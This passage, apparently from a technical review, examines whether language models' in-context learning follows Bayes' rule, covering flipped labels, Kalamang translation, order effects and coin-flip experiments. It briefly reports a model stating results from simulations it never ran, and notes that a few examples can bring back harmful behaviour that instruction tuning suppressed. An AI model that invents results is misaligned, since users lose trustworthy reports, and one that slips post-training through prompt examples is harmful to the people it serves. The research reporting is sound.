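In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary labels to measure learning. By their definition, a model that only recognises the task would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the inputs. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples.

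In the other condition, Pan and colleagues removed every description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, reassigning them for each question. Accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

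These results suggest that recognition appears early and learning emerges as models get larger, but random labels are an imperfect measure of recognition. If larger models recognise tasks better but are also misled more by wrong labels, the two effects could cancel, leaving accuracy with random labels flat even as recognition improves. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

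A model doesn't have to learn much to use numbers as labels. It can already tell good reviews from bad ones. The examples have to show that this difference is the relevant one and supply one bit of information, whether 0 or 1 stands for good. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning "an advanced form" of recognition.

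### A task from private messages

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) ran a stricter test in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They took private messages between two of the researchers, which could not have been in the training text, and asked models who had written each one. All but one of the Llama and Falcon models did better than guessing, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. The training text certainly covered the general idea of telling writers apart by style, but the models had to learn these two people's styles from the examples, which is more than learning a new name for a familiar class.

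Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test on nine standard datasets and measured log loss as well as accuracy. Random labels raised the log loss of the largest Llama 2 model on all nine, with an increase of 0.51 on film reviews. (Going from certainty in the correct label to a 50/50 guess would add 0.69, in natural logarithms.) Accuracy often changed much less, and the harm grew with the number of examples, so a test with 16 examples and no measure of confidence could easily miss it.

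A Bayes predictor would behave in much the same way. Suppose it considers two sources for the examples. One gives the usual label 95% of the time, and the other labels reviews at random. If 8 of 16 labels are wrong, the examples favour the random source by a factor of

(0.5 × 0.5)⁸ / (0.95 × 0.05)⁸ ≈ 590,000

Unless the random source had a tiny prior, the predictor now gives each label a probability close to 50%. The usual label is still slightly more probable, because the source that produces the usual labels keeps some probability. The predictor's top answers are therefore as accurate as before, although it has correctly inferred that the labels are random. A model that uses the labels can thus have good accuracy when they are random, a result that Min and colleagues took as a sign that models ignore the labels.

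All the models learned to give flipped labels more often than chance, even the small ones, which Wei and colleagues' results suggest should be unable to. But the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and the difference levelled off before the prompt was full. For the largest Llama 2, entropy was 0.17 higher with flipped labels on film reviews and 1.00 higher on news topics. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained many examples. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than normal ones, as expected if pretraining supplies a prior.

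The levelling off is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If the flipped rule had any prior probability, enough examples should make a Bayes predictor as certain of flipped labels as of normal ones. Kossen and colleagues concluded that preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect. However, their models could take only a few thousand tokens, and none had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

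### Hundreds of examples

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples in prompts of up to a million tokens. In one test, they swapped the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive" on financial news. With enough examples, accuracy on the swapped labels approached accuracy on the original ones. Short prompts or weaker models therefore probably explain at least part of the limit that Kossen and colleagues found.

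Gemini also learned to classify points described by 64 numbers and to track whether the count of ones in a 20-digit string was odd or even. Few-shot prompts had done poorly on both. For translation from English into Bemba, a language with little training text, using 997 sentence pairs instead of one raised the score by 15.3 points. The gain for Kurdish was 4.5 points.

On competition mathematics, the same model seemed mostly to recognise the task. Agarwal and colleagues gave it up to 500 problems without solutions, followed by four solved ones to show the format. It did as well as with full solutions, or better. Gemini could presumably already solve such problems, and more examples helped it settle on the right methods. Unlabelled points could not have helped in the same way on the task with 64 numbers, since only the labels show where one class ends and the other begins.

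Later experiments confirm that flipping familiar labels takes a lot of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same financial news and reports that a model needed substantially more examples to flip the labels than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swaps "yes" and "no" in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

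Small models still have trouble with flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they gave the flipped label for 51.6% of reviews in one film dataset and 52.6% in another, about what guessing would produce. The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and its opposite, but by definition no answer could. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, reports that flipped examples improved the results of every model it tested, including some of about 1.3 billion parameters that do not rely on attention. The two findings may be compatible. A model that starts out giving the usual labels scores far below 50% when the flipped ones count as correct, so it can improve a great deal just by reaching 50%.

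### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Learning a language requires far more information from the prompt than learning to swap two labels. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. They gave the models a word list, pairs of translated sentences and passages from a linguist's grammar. Claude 2 did best when it had all three, but a person who learned from the same kind of material did considerably better. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the whole grammar in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a human learner.

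This sounds as if the model had studied the grammar. To find out, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book into its translated examples and its explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model, on 100 sentences. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation in characters and words, and higher is better:

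| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Its sentence pairs with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but contributed little. A selection of the book's sentence pairs, about 800 tokens long, scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the improvement came from the translated examples. They found the same for Nepali and Guarani, where the examples alone scored up to 4 points higher than the full book.

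Their case is slightly weaker for translation into Kalamang. They report that the explanations added only 0.7 points there, but this compares the whole book with the glossed sentences. A gloss lists the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word, so the glossed sentences contain grammar too. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the translated examples as the book prints them. Gemini may be able to use grammar attached to a sentence, even if it gets little from pages of description.

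Aycock and colleagues also question the comparisons with human learners. Tanzer and colleagues' learner could pick up Kalamang from the test itself, and Google's learner rated their own translations along with the model's.

Whichever part of the book helped, Gemini must have taken new information from the prompt. A model trained without any Kalamang cannot recognise that *sor* means "fish". But translating with a word list and similar sentences is a familiar task, which Gemini could have recognised from pretraining while learning the words from the prompt. A single prompt can therefore involve both recognition and learning.

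### Rules in unfamiliar symbols

Natural language gives a model many clues about what a task might be. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) removed most of them by generating nine tasks with binary strings and arbitrary symbols. One was to decide whether a string has an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether a list of moves leads through a maze. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE each made 1.89 million predictions from prompts with up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

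Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a route through a maze, although the same simple type of machine can do both. For calculating a vending machine's final balance, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Standard methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks.

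The examples mattered more than the wording around them. When de Wynter replaced a task's description with random words, accuracy was sometimes zero with few examples but came close to normal with many. Changing the order of the examples made little difference. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label. This is hard to explain if the model was learning the rule from input-label pairs, though most of the prompts also described the task in words.

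Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, such as mazes of another size. The decline was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model work through steps. Their slope was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for bare examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust.

That verdict depends on de Wynter's demanding definition of learning, which requires a learner to do well on test inputs from any distribution. The usual definition in learning theory draws test inputs from the same distribution as the examples, and by that standard 94% out of a possible 95% would be nearly complete success. The results also don't show whether the models learned the rules from the examples or recognised rules they had already learned, because a model may be able to identify an even number of zeros whatever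 the symbols look like. The experiments left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still to have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar distributions.

### Is learning just selection from a broad prior?

A defender of the conditioning account can accept that models learn flipped labels and say that the flipped rule was already among the known tasks, with a low prior. This is not far-fetched, because pretraining text includes irony, secret codes and documents that redefine words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to flipped labels, or to arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", is consistent with Bayesian updating. The defender's reply requires the flipped rule to have a prior above zero, and some theories assume this for every task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), for example, assumes a finite set of tasks, each with a prior above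 zero.

A low prior would not be much of an obstacle. Suppose normal and flipped sources both follow their own rule 95% of the time, and the flipped rule starts with odds of one in a million. Each flipped example multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After five examples, the flipped rule is ahead:

19⁵ / 1,000,000 ≈ 2.5 to 1

If the sources instead follow their rules only 70% of the time, the 32 examples in Wei and colleagues' prompts would still outweigh a prior of one in 500 billion for the flipped rule. GPT-3 did not flip its answers after 32 examples, so either its prior for the flipped rule was practically zero, or it updated much less on the examples than Bayes' rule would.

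This shows that the reply can be tested if someone states the prior in advance. The prior then predicts roughly how many examples a model will need, and the prediction is wrong if the model needs far more. But if someone infers the prior from the result, no result can contradict the reply, because they can say that any rule the model learns was in the prior and any rule it fails to learn was not.

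A broad prior also does not by itself explain how a model generalises from examples. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling 100 reviews as positive or negative. After 99 labels, two ways remain, one with the last review positive and one with it negative. They are still equally probable, so the examples don't help predict the last label. Generalising requires a prior that favours some rules over others, so the selection account is incomplete without a description of which rules the prior favours.

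It also needs to specify how much the prior leaves open. Identifying a one-in-a-million rule takes only 20 bits, far less information than Kalamang's word list contains, and a model has to get nearly all of that list's 3,813 entries from the prompt. Calling this a selection from all possible languages would stretch "selection" to cover everything people normally mean by learning. The researchers' private messages fall in between, since the prior includes the fact that writers differ in style but not how these two differ.

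The claim is easiest to test when researchers control the training data. Mao and colleagues propose one such test, which checks whether a model can fit functions from outside the class it trained on. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a GPT-2 model with mathematical functions. They found that the model selected a function from within its training range and struggled with functions outside it.

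Nobody can list the tasks a large language model was trained on, but researchers can try to measure its prior separately. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for functions of several numerical inputs. The models learned new functions from examples almost as well as Gaussian process regression, a standard Bayesian method. Their measured prior favoured rougher functions when there were few inputs and smoother ones when there were many. If models select from this prior, they should need more examples to learn a smooth function of one input than an otherwise equally hard rough one. The opposite result would be evidence against the selection account, or at least against this estimate of the prior.

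A broader prior also has a drawback. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) show in theory that training distributions with more probability on unusual tasks make it easier to select the right task when conditions change, but make generalisation worse, especially from few examples. A model that could learn any rule from a prompt would therefore tend to need more examples to learn ordinary ones.

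## Whether examples shift predictions as Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule determines how a model's predictions should change with each example, as well as which task it should settle on. Suppose that a model gives a rare task a prior of 1% and a common task a prior of 99%, and that each example in the prompt is four times as likely under the rare task. Each example then multiplies the odds of the rare task by four, starting from 1 to 99:

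| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the rare task | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% | 98% |

Every example is equally strong evidence, but the first raises the posterior by 3 percentage points and the fourth by 33. If the two tasks call for different answers and the model always gives the more probable one, its answer stays the same for three examples and switches at the fourth. Accuracy can therefore jump abruptly even when the evidence builds up steadily.

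A lower prior delays the switch but does not make it more gradual. With a prior of one in 10,000, the posterior passes 50% at the seventh example instead of the fourth. Stronger examples make the switch earlier and steeper.

### Fitting the curve to real models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this curve into a formula that researchers can fit to a model's predictions. It gives the probability of the next example after n examples of the same task:

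p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior of the right task and ρ₋ is the prior of the alternatives. P₊ is the probability of an example under the right task, and P₋ is its probability under the alternatives. K measures how much evidence an example provides, since some examples are longer or more informative than others. With the priors above, K = 1, P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.2, the next example has a probability of 21% before any examples, 44% after three, 63% after four and 79% after six. It can't rise above 80%, because that is the example's probability under the right task.

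Arora and colleagues compared this law with two power laws, which earlier work had used for the same purpose, and with an S-shaped logistic curve. They first fitted all four to small transformers trained on GINC, Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents. Then they fitted them to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tests of reasoning, personality and safety. These are the typical errors, as a share of the average probability:

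| Law | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. Otherwise the four laws did about equally well, and most of the differences on the real models were not statistically significant. The similar performance is not surprising, because the Bayesian formula is a logistic curve in n and the logistic alternative is one in the logarithm of n. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, the fits show that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, not that it is correct.

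The fitted values on GINC are better evidence than the quality of the fit. The five sources were equally common in the training documents, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. K increased with the length of the examples, as Xie and colleagues' theory predicts.

The law can also help identify what post-training changes. If post-training only lowers the prior of an unwanted behaviour, a user can bring the behaviour back with a few examples. When each example is four times as likely under the unwanted task, reducing the prior a thousandfold delays the switch by five examples. If post-training lowers P₊ instead, the model gets worse at the task, and more examples cannot make up for that.

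Arora and colleagues tested this by training the GINC models further on documents from just one of the five sources. Small amounts of this training strongly changed the priors but not what the models had learned about each source. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed what the models had learned about each source. It lowered the probabilities they gave to typical text from every source, even the preferred one.

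The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower fitted prior for harmful behaviour than the base model, but its posterior still approached certainty with enough examples. Arora and colleagues conclude that real instruction tuning changes only the prior. Their results with preference optimisation show that this isn't true of all post-training. The fitted ρ₊ is the model's prior only if the model updates by Bayes' rule, and the fit doesn't establish that it does, because the other curves fit equally well.

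### Patients who do not exist

A model's average learning curve can look Bayesian even if its individual predictions violate Bayes' rule. Falck and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they explain with a drug trial. A company is comparing a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients. Halfway through, it gives the results so far to a language model and has the model generate results for the remaining 50 patients. The company repeats this many times and uses the average outcome to decide whether to continue the trial.

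In such a trial, the order of the patients carries no information about the drug. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally probable. For exchangeable data, a Bayes predictor must expect the same of the next patient as of any later one:

P(patient n+1 recovers | first n results) = P(patient n+k recovers | first n results), for every k

This is the martingale property. Researchers measure the right-hand side by having the model generate the patients in between, then averaging its predictions over many runs.

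The coins from earlier sections show why a Bayesian satisfies it. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after two heads and a tail is 3/5. Now let the predictor make up one more flip. With probability 3/5 it generates heads, and its next prediction is 4/6. With probability 2/5 it generates tails, and its next prediction is 3/6. The average is

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

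Each flip the model generates changes its prediction, but the changes average out to zero. Otherwise, the company's forecast would depend on how many imaginary patients the model had already generated.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They checked whether the average of the generated data drifted, and whether the correlation between two generated items depended on how far apart they were, which it should not for a Bayes predictor. A model failed if its results fell outside the range that such a predictor would produce by chance.

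| Data | Items observed | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed with coins that land heads 30% and 50% of the time |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

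On coin flips, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues think instruction tuning may be the reason.

They also tested whether the models became more certain at the right rate. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias should halve each time the number of observed flips quadruples. They measured a model's uncertainty by estimating the bias from each generated continuation and checking how widely the estimates varied. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

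The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, 63% of its 100-flip continuations will contain an error. Cao and colleagues found a similar drift in ordinary prose, where a model's uncertainty kept rising as it wrote. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises a related concern, that tests based on samples make it hard to separate a model's beliefs from artefacts of sampling, and works directly with the model's probabilities instead. The failures on normally distributed numbers are harder to dismiss, since those continuations were only half as long as the data the models had observed.

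### What the order of examples costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayes predictors for exchangeable data. They ask how much log loss the violations cost. Let b be the Bayes predictor's distribution for the next item, q_g the model's distribution when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's distributions over all orders. Then

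average of D(b ‖ q_g) = D(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left side is the model's average extra loss when it receives the examples in a random order. The first term on the right is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orders. J is the additional loss from using a single order, which is never negative and is zero if order has no effect.

For example, suppose the correct probability of heads is 60%, and the model gives 70% with the examples in one order and 50% in the other. The average of the two predictions is correct, so all of the error comes from the order of the examples. That error is only 0.03 bits per prediction, even though the two predictions differ by 20 percentage points. A model can therefore clearly fail a test of exchangeability even when the order of the examples adds very little error to its predictions.

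With 256 coin flips in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayes predictor, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011. With four possible symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (To rule out probabilities of zero, Chlon and colleagues mixed each prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution.)

These gaps are tiny compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip, but large compared with the loss a Bayes predictor still has after 256 flips. A Bayes predictor that has observed n flips loses about 0.72/n bits on the next one because it does not know the coin's exact bias. After 256 flips, it loses about 0.003 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 0.023 bits in total, as much as a Bayes predictor would lose after about 30 flips. The 14B model did about as well as a Bayes predictor would after 50 flips. So both models predicted well but made poor use of most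 of their evidence.

Chlon and colleagues point out that after 256 flips, a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies is also almost indistinguishable from a Bayesian one. The two are easier to tell apart with short prompts. After four examples with four possible symbols, the frequency predictor gives zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared, while the Bayesian predictor gives it some. Averaged over orderings of the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones.

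The extra log loss caused by sensitivity to order varies a lot in practice. Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders of the examples reduced its log loss by 0.003 bits on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and did not significantly change its accuracy. But when the prompt contained passages of evidence in varying order, the extra loss was 0.15 bits per token for the same model, compared with 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

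Falck and colleagues' results refute the claim that these models compute the exact posterior predictive for exchangeable data, but leave open whether the models approximate it closely. Chlon and colleagues show that they do on simple sequences, so a model sensitive to order need not predict badly. It remains unknown whether the models achieve this by inferring a latent task.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, shuffle the examples several times and average the predictions to make a model behave more like a Bayesian. They note that this addresses only one of two necessary conditions, that predictions not depend on the order of the examples. Predictions must also stay the same on average when the model adds its own answers to the examples. A predictor of coin flips that uses only the number of heads and tails meets the first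 condition, but it can violate the second by overestimating heads a little more as the sequence gets longer.

### When order is evidence

An exact Bayes predictor ignores the order of examples only if order was uninformative in its training text. In ordinary text, order is often informative. In a weather diary, for example, yesterday's entry is a better guide to today's weather than an entry from last month. If a predictor trained on such text assigns some probability to the prompt being a sequence that changes over time, rather than a set of independent examples, recent examples should count for more. The GINC documents were also ordered sequences, so the order effects there are less damaging to the theory than they would be for a predictor trained on independent examples.

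The same point applies to the martingale test. When a model generates a sequence one item at a time, probability theory guarantees that its predictions for a later item average to its overall forecast for that item. A failure therefore means that the model's forecast for later items differs from its forecast for the next one. That is wrong for patients in a drug trial, but it can be right for a story about a coin, where a long run of heads may set up a surprise.

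Order effects thus count against the conditioning account only if the order of similar examples carried no information in the training text. But a defender can't just assume that order was informative in whatever way would explain the results. If later examples have more influence on predictions, the training text should contain similar lists in which later items are better evidence of what comes next.

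Chlon and colleagues concluded that order affects predictions because transformers receive information about each token's position. Small transformers trained on coin flips without this information gave the same prediction for every order. With any of four common ways of encoding position, order had a small effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 but slightly increased the log loss. On another task, in which the first example mattered most, the same change raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. A general-purpose model needs information about order, but it has no reliable way to detect when order is irrelevant.

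### Order effects in few-shot prompts

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, in early tests on real tasks, GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when researchers only reordered its examples. In experiments by Lu and colleagues (2021), the best orders nearly matched the best results of the time on tasks such as classifying film reviews, while the worst did little better than guessing.

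Zhao and colleagues (2021) identified two biases behind such swings. A model tends to repeat the labels of the last few examples (recency bias) and to give whichever label is most common in the prompt (majority-label bias).

Majority-label bias is partly what Bayes' rule requires. If three of four examples are positive reviews and the examples are a random sample, positive reviews are probably more common than negative ones. If all proportions of positive reviews were equally likely beforehand, the next review has a 4/6 chance of being positive, ignoring its text. A shift toward the majority label is a bias only if it is larger than this implies, or if the prompt indicates that the examples are not a random sample. Bayes' rule does not justify recency bias unless the order of the examples is informative.

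Newer measurements show smaller effects. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on classification, exam questions and mathematics. For each task, they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples, at 2.3 points against 2.0. The prompts also contained 8 to 28 examples each, more than many early ones, so better models may not be the only reason for the smaller effects.

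Both averages are small, but their similarity is a problem for the Bayesian account. Reordering independent examples had almost as large an effect as using different ones, even though different examples contain different information and reordering adds none.

Li and colleagues could find a good order for a given dataset by trying up to 128 orders on separate questions. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. One might expect more to carry over if models simply gave more weight to the last examples, or if order carried the same information in every list. Recency bias still occurs, though. *SMMILE* (2025), which tests models on medical questions about images, reports that placing the most relevant example last makes a difference.

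### Biased priors and forgotten flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate errors in a model's prior from errors in its updating. They first gave open models 50 versions of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads more than half the probability. This is a poor prior for a real coin, though it may be a reasonable prediction of text, since writers plausibly mention heads more often than tails.

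The researchers then added a statement that the coin lands on heads a certain percentage of the time. The statement had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Example flips in the prompt had far more influence. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Larger models did not use the flips better, and in a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest tended to use them worse.

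This result is hard for the conditioning account to explain. If the statement is true, it settles the coin's bias, whereas three flips are very weak evidence of it. A Bayes predictor would ignore the statement only if such statements were unreliable in the training text or were rarely followed there by flips that matched them.

To examine the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin adds one to a count of heads or tails after each flip. It matched the general shape of the models' predictions but not the details. A modified rule fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Before each new flip, it multiplies both counts by a number γ slightly below 1:

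heads ← γ × heads + (1 if the flip is heads)

tails ← γ × tails + (1 if the flip is tails)

With γ = 0.94, for example, a flip counts half as much after 11 more flips. The estimate never becomes more precise than one based on about 32 undiscounted flips, however long the sequence. A discount of this size would be enough to explain why Qwen2.5-7B gained no more from 256 flips than a Bayesian gains from 30, although the gap could have other causes. Discounting might also help explain why certainty about flipped labels levelled off in Kossen and colleagues' experiments, since it limits how much evidence a model can accumulate.

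Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations from Bayes' rule to bad priors rather than faulty updating. But the models gave less weight to old flips, which is faulty updating if the coin never changes. In the test sequence the coin did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also have given old flips less weight. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the models made a mistake or correctly allowed for a coin that might change.

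### An exact posterior over programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a test in which the unknown is a computer program rather than a single number, as it is for a coin. They used a minimal programming language with five instructions for changing a row of bits, and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each extra instruction halves a program's prior probability, so shorter programs start out more probable. With the complete list, they could calculate the exact posterior after any set of examples.

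In one task, models received inputs and outputs of a hidden program and had to predict its output for a new input. In the other, they predicted an output one bit at a time, including where it would end. A score of 1 means a model's probabilities match the posterior exactly, and 0 is the worst possible score. Choosing 0, 1 or an end marker at random scores 0.5.

The models often gave correct answers, but their probabilities were far from the posterior. Of 81 runs with 46 models, 78 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33. Larger models were more accurate but did not score detectably higher. Instruction tuning lowered the score in both families where the comparison was possible. In 69 of the 81 runs, the probabilities were further from the posterior after one example than with no examples.

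These scores are weaker evidence about updating than they seem. The prompts said only that a fixed program had produced the data, without mentioning the programming language or the prior. As Ozelim and Zenil make clear, a model could therefore update perfectly from a different prior and still score badly. They also selected the test items in a way that disadvantaged the posterior. No output in the second task was shorter than three bits, yet the posterior gave the end an average probability of 37% after the first bit and 82% after the second. As a result, random key presses predicted the actual outputs better than the posterior did, with a log loss of 1.59 bits per token against 2.65. Predictions of where an output ends accounted for 89% of the models' distance from the posterior in this task. When Ozelim and Zenil left those predictions out, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than random key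 presses, but the gap was about a third as large.

Other results depend less on the choice of prior. The examples contained no errors, so each new one could only raise the posterior of the true program or leave it unchanged. With more examples, the models went from a wrong answer to a right one 13,702 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 6,545 times. The exact posterior made these changes 406 and 46 times, and it always returned to the right answer by the last example. Of the tasks that a model had solved at some point, it got 24% wrong after all eight examples. Bayes' rule does allow an occasional change from right to wrong. If the right answer is the most probable only because several wrong programs also produce it, an example that rules those programs out can make a wrong answer more probable. But this seems unlikely to explain changes as frequent and as late as the models'.

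A second argument uses the bound from the derivation of the Bayes predictor. When a program completely determines an output, a Bayesian's total log loss on that output can't exceed log(1/prior) for the program. The models' loss exceeded 10 bits on 87% of nearly 24,000 outputs, so any prior that explains their predictions must have given the true program a probability of less than one in a thousand. Such a prior is possible but would not be useful, since guessing uniformly among 0, 1 and the end marker loses about 11 bits on an output of six binary digits and an end marker.

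### Working out the posterior in writing

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also apply Bayes' rule by explicit calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented proteins. The prompt described eight kinds of protein, gave a prior for each and stated how likely each experimental result was for each kind. The model had to state its posterior after every experiment.

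Without written reasoning, all five models tested soon diverged widely from the correct posterior. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With written reasoning, three recent open models came close to the exact answer. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as an exact Bayesian reasoner that also chose its own experiments, and the model's remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

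In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so one has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method to use, but when it could not run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

In these successes, the model wrote down Bayes' rule and applied it. The same models failed when they had to give the probabilities immediately, so the successes do not show that next-token prediction follows the rule. A model whose immediate predictions break the rule can still reach the right posterior if it can write out the calculation and knows the prior and the likelihoods. A few-shot prompt does not state the prior or the likelihoods, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned in training.

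Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models have one consistent set of probabilities. They asked about related future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating and whether it would reach a higher one. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of question. Within a single chat, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, where the prompt included the earlier answers and the models could make later ones fit them.

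## Why wording and format change the answer

A model can also give contradictory answers to the same question worded in two ways. On the conditioning account, this isn't necessarily an error. A doctor might write "Is ibuprofen contraindicated in pregnancy?", while someone on a forum might write "can i take ibuprofen while pregnant". The two questions mean the same thing, but they tend to appear in different kinds of text, where they get different kinds of answers.

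### What a change of wording should do

Call the two wordings x and x′, and suppose there are only two kinds of text, z₁ and z₂. By Bayes' rule, switching from x′ to x multiplies the odds of z₁ by

[P(x | z₁) / P(x′ | z₁)] / [P(x | z₂) / P(x′ | z₂)]

The priors cancel out when the two wordings are compared. If the doctor's wording is ten times as common as the other in medical references and a tenth as common on forums, switching to it multiplies the odds that the text is a medical reference rather than a forum post by 100. If a single space is twice as common as a double space in both kinds of text, the choice between them doesn't change those odds.

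Suppose also that each kind of text gives the same answers to both wordings. The probability of an answer y then changes by

P(y | x) − P(y | x′) = [P(z₁ | x) − P(z₁ | x′)] × [P(y | z₁) − P(y | z₂)]

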